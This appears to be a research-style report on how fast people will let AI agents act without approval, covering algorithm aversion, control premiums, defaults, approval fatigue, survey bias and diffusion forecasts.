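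Agents can also fail at shops that would accept their orders. In the last week of November, 80% of agents' orders on Forter's network went through the shop's ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a person would. Security software designed to stop bots may block these agents, and fraud checks may decline their payments. OpenAI has published guidance for shops on letting its agents through and is working with Forter and other fraud-prevention companies. A count of completed orders leaves out shoppers who tried to delegate but whose agents got stuck at the checkout.

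## Why do people delegate more, or less, than they say they will?

Developers often give coding agents more freedom than their survey answers suggest, while few of the shoppers who were open to buying through AI have done so. People's answers and actions differ only when something affects the two differently, or when the person never really makes the choice. Even a strong general dislike of software wouldn't create a gap by itself, because someone who values control as much when choosing a setting as when answering a survey will refuse both times.

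### Do people dislike algorithms or just their mistakes?

Algorithm aversion can develop when people see an algorithm make mistakes, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first of their five experiments, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. They earned money for accurate predictions, and had to choose in advance between relying on their own and relying on a statistical model's. Before choosing, most of them saw 15 practice predictions alongside the correct answers. *An example data analysis*, a tutorial that reworks the original data, gives the results:

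| Practice predictions seen | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| Their own | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| The model's | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) |

Most people who had seen the model at work rejected it, although relying on it would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for relying on themselves. Seeing their own mistakes made almost no difference.

Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In another of the experiments, people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Those who hadn't seen any predictions expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. Someone who tells a pollster they would use a shopping agent may be imagining one that never orders the wrong size. They may then give up on a real one after its first mistake, and so delegate less than they said they would.

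Mistakes can also have the opposite effect, leading people to delegate more than they say they will. US drivers became more afraid of self-driving cars around the time an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Such news can make millions of people more cautious in surveys, while those whose own cars have never failed keep using driver assistance. But in the Mannheim investment experiment, participants were no quicker to abandon the algorithm after a mistake than to abandon the human.

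Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes another explanation, from later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti. Human forecasts vary more in quality than an algorithm's, so they are more likely to be almost exactly right but also more likely to be badly wrong. Some people accept the greater risk of a bad forecast for the better chance of a near-perfect one. If this explanation is right, people should be more reluctant to let software pick shares than to let it pay the electricity bill, because there is no way to pay a bill exceptionally well.

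Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite of algorithm aversion. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds), and let them revise their guess. Some participants thought the advice came from an algorithm, and others thought it came from people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people. Researchers who were asked to predict the result of a similar experiment expected people to prefer human advice.

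These findings conflict less than their names suggest. In the 2015 experiment, most people who hadn't seen the model make mistakes also chose it. Logg and colleagues found that people preferred algorithms less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate, or when they had forecasting expertise. Their main experiments were about advice, which people can accept while still making the decision themselves, so someone might trust an algorithm more than a stranger and still not want it to act for them.

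### Keeping a little control

A little control over an algorithm's predictions can make people much more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict students' maths scores and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was used by 32% of participants who had to accept its predictions unchanged and 76% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

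How much people could adjust a model's predictions hardly affected whether they used it. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% used a model they couldn't change, compared with 68% when they could adjust its predictions by up to 2 percentiles and 71% when the limit was 10. Most people adjusted less than they were allowed to, and those who could move a prediction by 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average.

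People may delegate more than they say they will because many polls ask about agents that act "without approval", while actual products usually let the user interrupt, cancel or set a limit. Claude Code's auto-approve setting fits this explanation, since users who stop approving each step can still interrupt. But control isn't enough if the product is inconvenient. Few shoppers bought anything through Instant Checkout, although it gave them the final say on every purchase.

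### How much is deciding for yourself worth?

People may want to decide for themselves even when they think someone else would decide equally well. The control premium is the expected payoff they will give up to keep control of a decision. Owens, Grossman and Fackler measured it in *The Control Premium* (2014) by letting people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their beliefs about both people's chances, participants would have made the most money by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

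Overconfidence doesn't explain this result, because the calculation uses the participants' own beliefs. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz used a different method. They found the point at which each participant was indifferent between making a decision and delegating it, then asked how much the participant valued each option's possible payoffs when no decision was attached. Most people valued the payoffs from delegating more than those from deciding, so they must have been getting something other than money from making the decision.

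If the same premium applied to shopping, someone who could gain $100 by doing a task themselves would delegate it only if an agent could gain them roughly $109 to $118. The analogy is loose because the experiments didn't involve software, and delegating a quiz question saves no time.

Recent research suggests that reluctance to use AI is partly the wish to decide for oneself. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, and asked the same participants about delegating to an AI and to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew both would outperform them, but were more willing to delegate to the AI. If they had been asked only about AI, their reluctance would have looked like distrust of machines.

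The control premium creates a gap only if people place a different value on control when the choice is real. In a survey, insisting on control is free, whereas keeping it in practice can cost time or money. That would lead people to delegate more than they say. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, provide some evidence in three experiments with about 210 people each. Participants rated whether they preferred an algorithm or a human expert on a seven-point scale. The researchers varied how good a result each one promised, and whether the participant had the final say. This is how far each change moved preferences towards the algorithm:

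| Experiment | Better result from the algorithm | Final say over the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Investment of a real £1 | 2.0 points | No significant effect |
| Imagined dating service | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

Control had a small effect on which agent people chose when they imagined investing, and no detectable effect when they had real money. It had a large effect when they were choosing someone to date, perhaps because people are less willing to accept someone else's idea of a good match. The difference between the two investment experiments fits the idea that people overstate their wish for control, but it is weak evidence because the first effect was already small and few people would insist on supervising £1 that a researcher had just given them. Participants also had to choose one of the two agents, so they couldn't make the investment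 decision alone.

The robo-adviser experiment by Filiz and colleagues is a counterexample. Most participants chose to do the task themselves, even though it cost them money.

### When people would rather not decide

Some decisions are unpleasant, and delegating them can be a relief. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked people in Germany and the US to choose between a donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and one that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants could decide themselves or delegate the decision, to an AI in some groups and to another person in others. The choice was hypothetical for some participants and real for the rest, with one in ten of the real donations carried out.

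| Available delegate | Delegated a hypothetical choice | Delegated a real choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25.9% | 29.7% | +3.8 points |
| Another person | 20.7% | 15.9% | −4.7 points |

The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the differences are a fair estimate of how real consequences changed behaviour. When the consequences were real, people delegated slightly more to AI and slightly less to other people than the hypothetical answers suggested. Of those who found the decision very difficult, 41% delegated, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy.

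Hüholt and Szech think that people delegate to avoid responsibility, and that AI makes this easier because nobody knows exactly how good it is at moral decisions. A hypothetical choice carries little responsibility, so people have less reason to delegate it. Participants in the hypothetical groups also didn't have to choose a charity if they refused to delegate, so refusing took no effort, as in most opinion polls.

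The same motive could affect a manager deciding which employee to lay off. It seems less relevant to shoppers, because choosing running shoes isn't much of a moral burden and some people enjoy it.

### Defaults and inertia

A default can produce delegation without any change in what people want. Madrian and Shea, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), studied a large US company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Of those hired in the year after the change, 86% were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, even though the earlier group had had longer to join. Most employees enrolled automatically also kept the company's default contribution rate and fund, a combination that very few earlier employees had chosen.

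The second result matters for AI agents because a default can set how much people delegate as well as whether they do. If an agent comes with a $200 spending limit, many users who would have entered $50 or $500 in a blank field may keep the default.

Inertia can lead people to delegate more or less than they said they would. People who said they didn't want delegation may never switch it off if it is the default, and people who said they would automate their bills may never do so if manual control is the default. Claude Code's users have had both kinds of default, with manual approval until August 2026 and auto mode on most plans since.

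Defaults have less influence when people dislike them enough, because annoyance can prompt people to make a choice. Drivers, for example, were much less likely to leave lane departure systems on in cars that used sounds and visual warnings than in cars that mostly used vibrations. A default that doesn't bother people may last for years.

### Approval fatigue and falling vigilance

Approval fatigue can lead users to stop exercising much control even when they leave approval requirements on. It may explain why Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

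Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, each request takes 20 seconds to read properly, and one in 1,000 is harmful. A user who read every request would spend about 17 minutes a day reading and find one harmful request every 20 working days, or about one for every five and a half hours of reading. That may be worth it to protect a hospital's records, but not a hobby website. Approving some requests out of habit could therefore be a sensible use of time, although people who have stopped reading can't easily tell when the stakes have risen.

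People who approve an agent's actions with little scrutiny delegate more than they say, and neither surveys nor settings show this. A developer can truthfully tell a pollster that they approve every action while giving the agent nearly as much freedom as if it didn't have to ask.

Vigilance can also fall without any approval requests, because nothing goes wrong. After a month of using Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers were far more likely to take both hands off the wheel. The two problems need different solutions, because fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue but could also make people less vigilant by giving them less to do.

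Not everyone follows this pattern. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than beginners did, and one group of drivers in a later Volvo study was often distracted from the start, before they could have formed a habit.

### What people learn from using an agent

People who use an agent without problems tend to see it as less risky, and may then delegate more than they would have predicted. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes experiments in which people played cooperation games either themselves or through an AI. They were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more, and less likely if they had done better on their own.

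People who have some control over a model's predictions are more forgiving as they learn how well it performs. In the last experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 818 people made a first round of ten predictions with a model's help. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the model's predictions were more satisfied, and more willing to keep using it after finding out how it had done, than those who had to accept them.

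People can misjudge an agent from their own experience when its serious mistakes are rare. If an agent makes a costly mistake in one purchase out of 500, about 90% of people who use it for 50 purchases will never see one, and they may conclude that it is safer than it is. The other 10% may give up on an agent that still makes fewer mistakes than they do. Experience would then lead most people to delegate more than they had planned and a few to delegate much less.

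Early surveys leave all this out. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked people how much they would want AI to do in 100 tasks. On average, respondents did not favour full automation for any task. Willingness to delegate was most strongly linked to trust in the AI, and was not significantly linked to any measure of risk. Each task got only about five answers in each version of the survey, and few respondents could have used an AI that did most of these tasks. If trust matters most, their answers could change quickly as they try better systems.

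The share of Claude Code sessions on full auto-approve doubles between beginners and the most experienced users, which fits this account, although people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it. The Indian brokerage's portfolio tool is an exception, because the median client used it once.

### When someone else decides

Employers, platforms and competitors can decide whether to delegate before the user does. In *Aversion to hiring algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) let workers in an online experiment choose whether a human manager or an algorithm would decide which of two workers to hire. In the basic version, they chose the manager more often. Job applicants rarely get that choice, so even an accurate survey of what they want would poorly predict how many of them algorithms will judge.

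Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that people preferred the AI as a delegate, but their participants were handing over their own decisions, while the workers were choosing who would judge them. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. People may want a human judge who can notice their strengths, but not want another human to take over their work.

Competition can also lead people to delegate while they remain reluctant. A freelance translator who dislikes AI agents might start using one because rivals now deliver in half the time. That shows they would rather delegate than lose clients, but not that they would delegate if nobody else did.

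Other people's decisions can also reduce delegation, as when shops block shopping agents. Giving staff access to an agent doesn't ensure that they will use it. Few people with ChatGPT accounts through an organisation had recently used Codex, though many of OpenAI's own staff had.

### Do people know what they want from AI?

People may answer a survey honestly and still be wrong about themselves. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help them draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort they would take to write, the importance of the sender, and whether they were routine. Participants then ranked these factors by how much each had influenced their choices.

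Participants ranked urgency first of the four factors, but it had no correlation with their choices. Effort had a correlation of about 0.6. The researchers then used a single set of weights for the four factors to predict everyone's choices. Weights based on the participants' rankings predicted 57.7% of choices correctly, compared with 61.3% for weights based on the choices participants had made.

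The improvement is small, and treating all four factors as equally important was right 58.9% of the time. Participants also ranked effort only slightly below urgency, so Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a complete reversal. Participants chose between imaginary emails, so the study compares two kinds of statement rather than statements with real behaviour. It still shows that asking people for their reasons can be less informative than giving them specific cases. "Would you let an agent pay a $40 water bill?" is likely to work better than "What would make you trust an agent?"

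People who misjudge how much they will delegate can err in either direction. Someone who thinks they would use an agent for urgent jobs might delegate fewer of those than they expect and more of the tedious ones. In the Heidelberg copy-trading experiment, what people said about their tendency to follow others didn't significantly predict who copied. But what people say sometimes matches what they do. In Mantel's survey, households that disliked automatic withdrawals were less likely to pay bills electronically.

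### Does using an agent show consent?

When people say they want to approve every action but then let an agent act freely, one view is that their conduct shows what they really want. It is easier to say you value control than to give up an hour a day to keep it, and most people evidently don't think it is worth the time. On this view, companies and regulators shouldn't force users to approve actions that they have shown they don't want to check.

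The opposing view is that behavior reveals little when people are following a default, tired of being asked, or unaware of what could go wrong. The law professor Daniel Solove makes a related argument in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021). The "privacy paradox" is that people say they care about privacy but give away personal data for very little. Solove argues that this isn't a contradiction, because each choice concerns a particular risk in a particular setting, while survey answers concern how much privacy matters in general. A shopper who lets a supermarket track their purchases in return for a discount hasn't shown that they would share their medical records. People also deal with far too many companies to manage every privacy risk carefully.

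A developer who turns off an agent's permission checks for a weekend project hasn't agreed to let it work unchecked on their employer's customer database.

What people say about an agent after they start delegating may also be unreliable. Hüholt and Szech found that people rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when they could hand it a real decision and 2.63 when the decision was hypothetical. The difference is small, but the researchers think people talked themselves into trusting the AI because they wanted to delegate. If so, a user who reports trusting their agent may partly be justifying a choice they have already made.

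Taken too far, though, this second view would let anyone dismiss any choice they disapproved of. It also applies to cautious users, since a person who never turned on auto-approve may have been following a default too. Their behavior is therefore no better evidence that they wanted to check every step. Survey answers are not neutral either, because they depend heavily on the wording of the question.

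A better approach is to ask which choices people would still make if conditions changed. In Madrian and Shea's data, about 49% of employees joined the retirement plan when they had to sign up, and about 14% stayed out even when the company enrolled them automatically. If the employees under the two policies were otherwise alike, roughly 37% would have gone along with either default. What employees did is some evidence of what they wanted in the case of the 49% and the 14%, but very little in the case of the 37%.

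Researchers could do the same with AI agents by randomly setting new users' default to manual approval or auto mode and counting how many switch. They could also show users what the agent had done unsupervised, then ask them to choose again. If people made the same choice under either default, and kept to it once they knew the risks, that would be much better evidence of consent than a usage log.

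A forecaster doesn't need that evidence. The company in Madrian and Shea's study could have predicted the next year's enrolment quite accurately from the 86% figure, without knowing how many employees wanted to save. An AI company can similarly predict how many users will leave auto mode on. But someone who left it on while fixing a website may never have considered that the agent could delete customer records, and in that case they can hardly have consented to the deletion.

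## How well do stated intentions predict adoption?

Before an AI agent has users, forecasters have little to go on except what people say they will do. Economists, psychologists and market researchers have compared such statements with later behaviour for decades. They find that the statements help predict behaviour, though forecasters usually have to correct them first. Nobody has measured the right correction for AI agents, and it isn't clear whether it should raise or lower the forecast.

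### Hypothetical bias

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. Economists usually measure it by asking people how much they would pay for something, such as a hunting permit, and comparing the answers with what people pay in a real sale. If the average answer is $15 and the average payment is $10, people have overstated what they would pay by a factor of 1.5.

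*What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 experiments and found that the values people stated hypothetically were, on average, about 3 times their actual values. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) included only studies that used the same method to measure both. The mean ratio across its 83 comparisons was still 2.6, but a few extreme results, one as high as 25, raised it. The median was only 1.35, so people typically overstated by about a third.

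The bias also grows with the sum. In a model that Murphy and colleagues fitted to the data, people who say they would pay $10 do pay about $10, while those who say $32.50 pay about half that. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average overstatement of 21% across 77 studies, again larger for more valuable products. But Kanya et al. (2019) found that stated amounts averaged 3.2 times real ones, with results ranging from 0.7 to 11.8, so no single correction works for everything.

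Most of these studies find that people overstate what they would do. That fits the shoppers who were open to ordering through an AI assistant but didn't. Overstated reluctance is the opposite pattern, in which people say they will keep control and then hand it over. The closest thing to a measure of hypothetical bias in delegating to AI comes from Hüholt and Szech's charity experiment, where people delegated imaginary decisions 0.87 times as often as real ones, slightly understating how much they would delegate.

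Surveys may overstate whichever choice takes more money or effort in real life. They overstate willingness to pay because respondents can say yes without spending anything. They would overstate reluctance to delegate for a similar reason, since respondents can insist on control without doing the work it requires. For a shopping agent, the error could go either way, because delegating takes more effort than shopping unaided until the user has connected a payment card, and less afterwards. Researchers could test this explanation by varying how much work each option takes.

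### Do people who intend to act go on to do it?

A forecaster also needs to know whether the people who say they will delegate are the ones who do. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites a summary of 422 studies in which the average correlation between intentions and later behaviour was 0.53. Intentions therefore account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour (0.53 squared).

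Correlations can overstate how much intentions affect behaviour, because someone who already runs every week will both intend to run and do it. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, avoided this problem by collecting 47 experiments that gave randomly chosen people a treatment to strengthen their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how much people normally differ) and behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person exceeded about 75% of untreated people in intention but only about 64% in behaviour.

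Suppose 20% of people intend to use a shopping agent and 20% use one. On the same assumption, a campaign with these effects would raise intended use to about 43%, but actual use to only about 32%. When stated openness jumps, forecasters should therefore expect a smaller jump in use.

Most of the gap between intentions and adoption comes from people who intend to act and don't. They forget, put it off, or never take the necessary first step, such as linking a card. People who say no are individually more predictable. Yet *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) notes that in many studies most purchases came from people who had reported no plan to buy, because there were so many of them. For example, if 10 out of 100 households plan to buy a car and 40% of those do, they make 4 purchases. If 8% of the other 90 households buy one, they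 make about 7.

### Familiar and new products

Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (2007) found that purchase intentions predict buying better for existing products than for new ones, and better over short periods than long ones. Their research first circulated in 1997 as *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*

In three field studies, Alexander (2008) found that people were less likely to follow through on plans to buy really new products than on plans to buy improved versions of familiar ones, and that the difference grew with time. People planning to buy something really new were also less likely to have worked out how they would do it.

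For products with a sales history, forecasters can check what share of the people who said they would buy in the previous survey did so, then apply that rate to the latest survey. Armstrong and colleagues tested four such methods on car sales in France and the US and on US mobile phone subscriptions. Combining the four cut forecast errors by about a third compared with extending past sales. In the French data, the typical error fell from 3.3% to 2.3% of the number of buyers.

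The mobile phone data, from 1993 to 1996, are the most relevant to AI agents because the product was still fairly new and spreading quickly. Surveys reduced the error by about 40% in six-month forecasts but only about a quarter in twelve-month forecasts, and there were just four twelve-month forecasts. An earlier study of car and house sales had found that past sales predicted better than intentions. Armstrong and colleagues reanalysed its data, got the same result, and couldn't fully explain why the findings conflicted.

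They also make no claim about new products, which have no conversion rate of their own. Forecasters can borrow one from a similar product, but the candidates for AI agents disagree wildly:

| Source of the rate | Said they would | Did | Forecast if 30% say they would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial's surveys on ordering through AI | 58% | 6% | 3% |
| German survey on investment algorithms | 48% | 7% | 4% |
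| Hüholt and Szech's charity experiment | 25.9% | 29.7% | 34% |

The first two rates come from people who may not have had a chance to act, and the third from people who had to decide on the spot. A forecaster would need to know which situation the new agent's users will be in.

### Asking for a chance instead of a yes or no

Someone with a 20% chance of buying a car will usually tell a pollster they don't plan to, and a yes-or-no survey then counts them as no chance at all. Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, tested a scale with 11 points, from 0 ("no chance, almost no chance") to 10 ("certain, practically certain"). The points in between had labels such as "slight possibility (2 in 10)". The average answer serves as a forecast. Here is an invented example with 100 households, asked about the next six months:

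| Chance of buying a car | Households | Expected purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Practically none | 70 | 0 |
| 2 in 10 | 20 | 4 |
| 5 in 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Practically certain | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **100** | **12** |

A yes-or-no question might have found only the six households that were practically certain.

Households in Juster's July 1964 survey underestimated how likely they were to buy a car. The roughly 800 US households put their chance of buying one within six months at 12% on average, but 17% did, even though strikes had made new cars scarce.

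A forecaster could have corrected for this using Juster's earlier pilot of 192 households in a Detroit suburb. The average answer there was 17%, but 22% of households bought a car, so the answers were 5 points too low on average. Adding 5 points to the later survey's 12% gives 17%, which matches the share who bought in that survey. Multiplying 12% by 22/17 gives about 15.5%, also closer than the uncorrected 12%.

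The exact match was partly luck, since the pilot households weren't a random sample and Juster changed the scale's wording between the two surveys. Still, a correction based on the same kind of question about the same product was far more accurate than a general rule would have been. For example, applying List and Gallet's factor of 3, which concerns prices, would have cut the forecast to 4%.

Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, also recommend asking for probabilities, but add that forecasters still need a scale to convert the answers.

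### What people expected of self-driving cars

Some surveys ask what people expect to happen rather than what they plan to do. In early 2019, AAA (2019) found that 55% of Americans thought most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029. It warned that this might be too optimistic given how many vehicles were already on the road. Americans have nearly 300 million vehicles and buy roughly 16 million new ones a year. Even if every new car sold from now until the end of 2029 could drive itself, those cars would make up less than a fifth of the total. The prediction could come true only if it counted cars that a driver must supervise, or if software updates made older cars self-driving.

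People can expect a technology to spread without wanting it. MediaPost's *71% Of Americans Afraid To Ride In Self-Driving Vehicles* covers the same survey of 1,000 adults, so at least a quarter of them must have been afraid to ride in self-driving cars but still expected them to take over. Gallup found that even in the groups most willing to own or lease a driverless car, large majorities would rather have a car they drive themselves.

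AAA's *Automated Vehicle Survey* (2019) found that, among people who doubted that most cars would drive themselves by 2029, 53% thought people wouldn't trust self-driving cars and 52% thought people wouldn't want to give up driving. Only 34% thought the technology wouldn't be ready. These sceptics were probably right about the timing, but not about the reasons. In late 2026, Tesla's FSD still needs supervision and Waymo sells rides rather than cars, so most drivers have never had the choice of owning a fully self-driving car.

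Forecasts of automation can also be too low. The number of UK Direct Debits passed the trade association's forecast for 2026 two years early. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of respondents using AI agents rose by more than the share who had planned to start, though the two samples may not be comparable.

### Describing preferences to an AI agent

People may also find it hard to put their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 US adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, such as a certain prize or an 80% chance of a bigger one. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Finally, they chose between 13 new pairs, and the researchers checked how many of these choices Claude Opus 4.5 could predict:

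| What Claude knew about the person | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Their written instructions | 71% |
| Their 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Just two earlier choices were as useful as the instructions people wrote, provided the choices weren't easy. Instructions written by Claude did about as well as the choices, so words can convey these preferences, but people struggle to find the right words.

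Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. They had to pick either their instructions or their choices to guide an agent that might determine their bonus. When one was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Nobody in the experiment could refuse to have an agent, so it doesn't measure willingness to delegate. Both the instructions and the choices could affect real payments, so it doesn't measure hypothetical bias either. The instructions were useful, producing two-thirds as much improvement as the choices did. The choices had a built-in advantage because they were about lotteries much like the ones Claude had to predict.

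Pollsters who ask about specific cases can have the same advantage if the cases resemble the decisions they want to forecast and aren't ones that nearly everyone would answer the same way.

### How to read a survey about delegation

The most informative answers come from people who can already delegate the action and have some experience of doing so. Sheeran and Webb found that intentions predict behaviour best when they are stable, and that experience makes them more stable, at least until the behaviour becomes habitual. A pollster can check stability by asking the same people again a month later. If many have changed their minds, the first answers are a poor basis for a forecast.

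When someone firmly says they won't use an agent, that is stronger evidence that they won't seek one out than that they would switch off one that came with their phone or job.

Stated intentions to buy a car can stay useful for about a year. Armstrong and colleagues expect intentions to predict well when the decision is important, people have a plan they can carry out, and new information is unlikely to change it. Intentions to use AI agents often don't meet the last condition. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout and withdrew it within six months, so anyone who had planned to use it the following summer couldn't. A few months is a sensible limit for relying on stated intentions about a particular agent, though nobody has measured how quickly they go out of date.

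Better questions name the action, the amount, the level of autonomy and the period:

| Common question | Better question |
|---|---|
| Are you open to AI shopping for you? | What are the chances, from 0 to 10, that in the next three months you will let an agent buy groceries for under $50 without asking you first? |
| Do you want to approve everything an agent does? | Would you rather approve 40 requests a day, or let the agent work and read a summary in the evening? |
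| Will most people use AI agents in five years? | In the past month, has an agent paid for anything for you? Did you approve the payment? |

Pollsters should then contact the same people three months later, find out what they did, and record who had access to a suitable agent. Asking people about a purchase can change whether they make it, so pollsters should also follow a similar group who never got the first survey. After two or three rounds, forecasters would have a conversion rate for AI agents and wouldn't need to borrow one from robo-advisers.

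## How fast will people hand consequential actions to AI agents?

Before an AI agent can act for someone without asking, that person must have access to one, try it, keep using it and let it act freely. People drop out at each step, so very few may complete all four even if each step is fairly common. A survey of intentions covers at most one or two of these steps, so a forecast has to estimate each step separately.

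### A forecast in four parts

Multiplying four shares gives the percentage of adults whose agent habitually acts without approval:

$$\text{access} \times \text{trial} \times \text{retention} \times \text{free use}$$

Each number is a share of the people who completed the previous step. Access means having an agent available and a use for it. Free use means letting the agent act without approving each action, even if there are limits on what it may do.

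Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of adults have access to an agent, 30% of those try it, 50% of those who try it keep using it, and 25% of those who keep using it let it act freely. Then 2.25% of all adults let an agent act freely.

Suppose the company changes the default so that the agent acts without asking unless the user objects, and 80% of the remaining users keep that setting. The result rises to 7.2%, more than three times the earlier figure, though nobody's attitude has changed. Claude Code's default changed in a similar way in August 2026. A new default could also drive some users away, and if retention fell from 50% to 40%, the result would be about 5.8%.

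Small errors in the four numbers add up. If each were too high by a factor of 1.5, the true result would be 0.4% instead of 2.25%, and if each were too low by the same factor, it would be 11%. The errors will usually cancel out to some extent, but a forecast like this can't be precise. It is more useful for showing which number matters most and what evidence would improve it:

| Part | Evidence that informs it | Main weakness |
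|---|---|---|
| Access | Counts of eligible subscribers, and of shops and banks that accept agents | People with access may have no use for an agent |
| Trial | Surveys of use, counts of first purchases, and stated intentions once rescaled | People often count chatbots as agents |
| Retention | Logs that follow the same users for months | Companies rarely publish them |
| Free use | Settings, approval rules and logs of unapproved actions | The default may explain most of it |

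Retention is the hardest to estimate. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees, 50% used AI at work and 28% used it at least a few times a week. These frequent users were 56% of all users, so 50% seems a reasonable guess for retention. But people who tried AI and gave up may not have counted themselves as users, so true retention could be lower. The survey also covered AI of every kind, most of which only gives advice.

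More people are starting to use AI than are starting to use it regularly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of US adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025, while daily use rose from 14% to 21%. That is about one additional daily user for every two people who started using AI.

### Gradual spread and sudden jumps

Marketing researchers often forecast how a new product will spread with the Bass model, named after Frank Bass, who tested it on sales of eleven consumer durables in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Bass assumed that some people buy a product on their own initiative and others buy it because people around them already have. The formula is

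$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1 - F)$$

where F is the share of eventual buyers who have bought the product by time t, p measures how readily people buy it unprompted, and q measures how strongly they imitate earlier buyers. The left side is the speed at which F grows. At the start F is zero, so only p matters. Imitation then speeds things up until few people are left to convert.

With typical annual values of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, about 4% of eventual buyers have the product after one year, 15% after three, 33% after five and 81% after ten. These figures form an S-shaped curve. The model works well when people decide one at a time and learn from each other, as they might when buying a robot vacuum cleaner.

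A change of default breaks that pattern. Suppose 20% of an agent's users let it act freely in one quarter, 22% in the next and 25% in the one after that. A Bass curve fitted to those figures would predict a little under 30% in the fourth quarter. If the company then makes free action the default, the share might be 80%. Refitting the curve afterwards makes the forecast worse, because the jump looks like extremely strong imitation and implies that the last 20% will soon follow, when those users have just changed their settings to refuse.

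The model also leaves out the possibility that people stop using a product after adopting it. That hardly matters for refrigerators, but someone can turn off an agent's permissions in seconds.

Bass curves can be badly wrong early on, even without a sudden change. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compared forecasts of how many households would install solar panels. The Bass forecasts were off by 47% on average, compared with 16% for a model of how individual households weigh costs and benefits over time. The researchers attribute the Bass errors to the early stage of the market, when adoption had not yet started to follow an S-shape. Payments by AI agents are probably at a similar stage.

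Forecasters would do better to use this kind of curve only to predict how many people will try an agent, and to treat each change to a default setting as a separate event. For each change, they would estimate how likely the company is to make it and how many users would reverse it.

### Which actions will people hand over first?

The answer depends on whether a mistake can be undone, who pays for it, how easily the user can check the agent's work, and who chooses the setting:

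| Action | Can it be undone? | Who bears the loss? | Can the user check it? | Who chooses the setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible work, such as editing a file | Usually | The user or their employer | Often, by testing or reading it | The agent's maker, then the user or employer |
| Small routine purchases | Often, by returning the item | The shopper, the shop or the card company | Easily | The shopper, within the payment company's rules |
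| Large payments and trades | Rarely | Mostly the customer | The amount is easy to check, but not whether it was wise | The customer, if the bank or broker allows agents |
| Medical and legal decisions | Sometimes | The patient or client, and perhaps the professional | Only with expert knowledge | Professionals, employers and regulators |

People have more reason to check large payments than small ones, because checking takes the same time but can prevent a larger loss. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 500 wrong and the whole sum is lost. The expected loss is 8 cents on a $40 grocery order and $40 on a $20,000 transfer. Few people would spend a minute checking to save 8 cents, but nearly everyone would to save $40. Even people who trust their agent with groceries therefore have good reason to keep approving large transfers themselves.

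These are guesses for US adults at the end of 2028, not measurements:

| Action | Access | Trial | Retention | Free use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible work | 60% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 9.6% |
| Small routine purchases | 40% | 20% | 50% | 25% | 1.0% |
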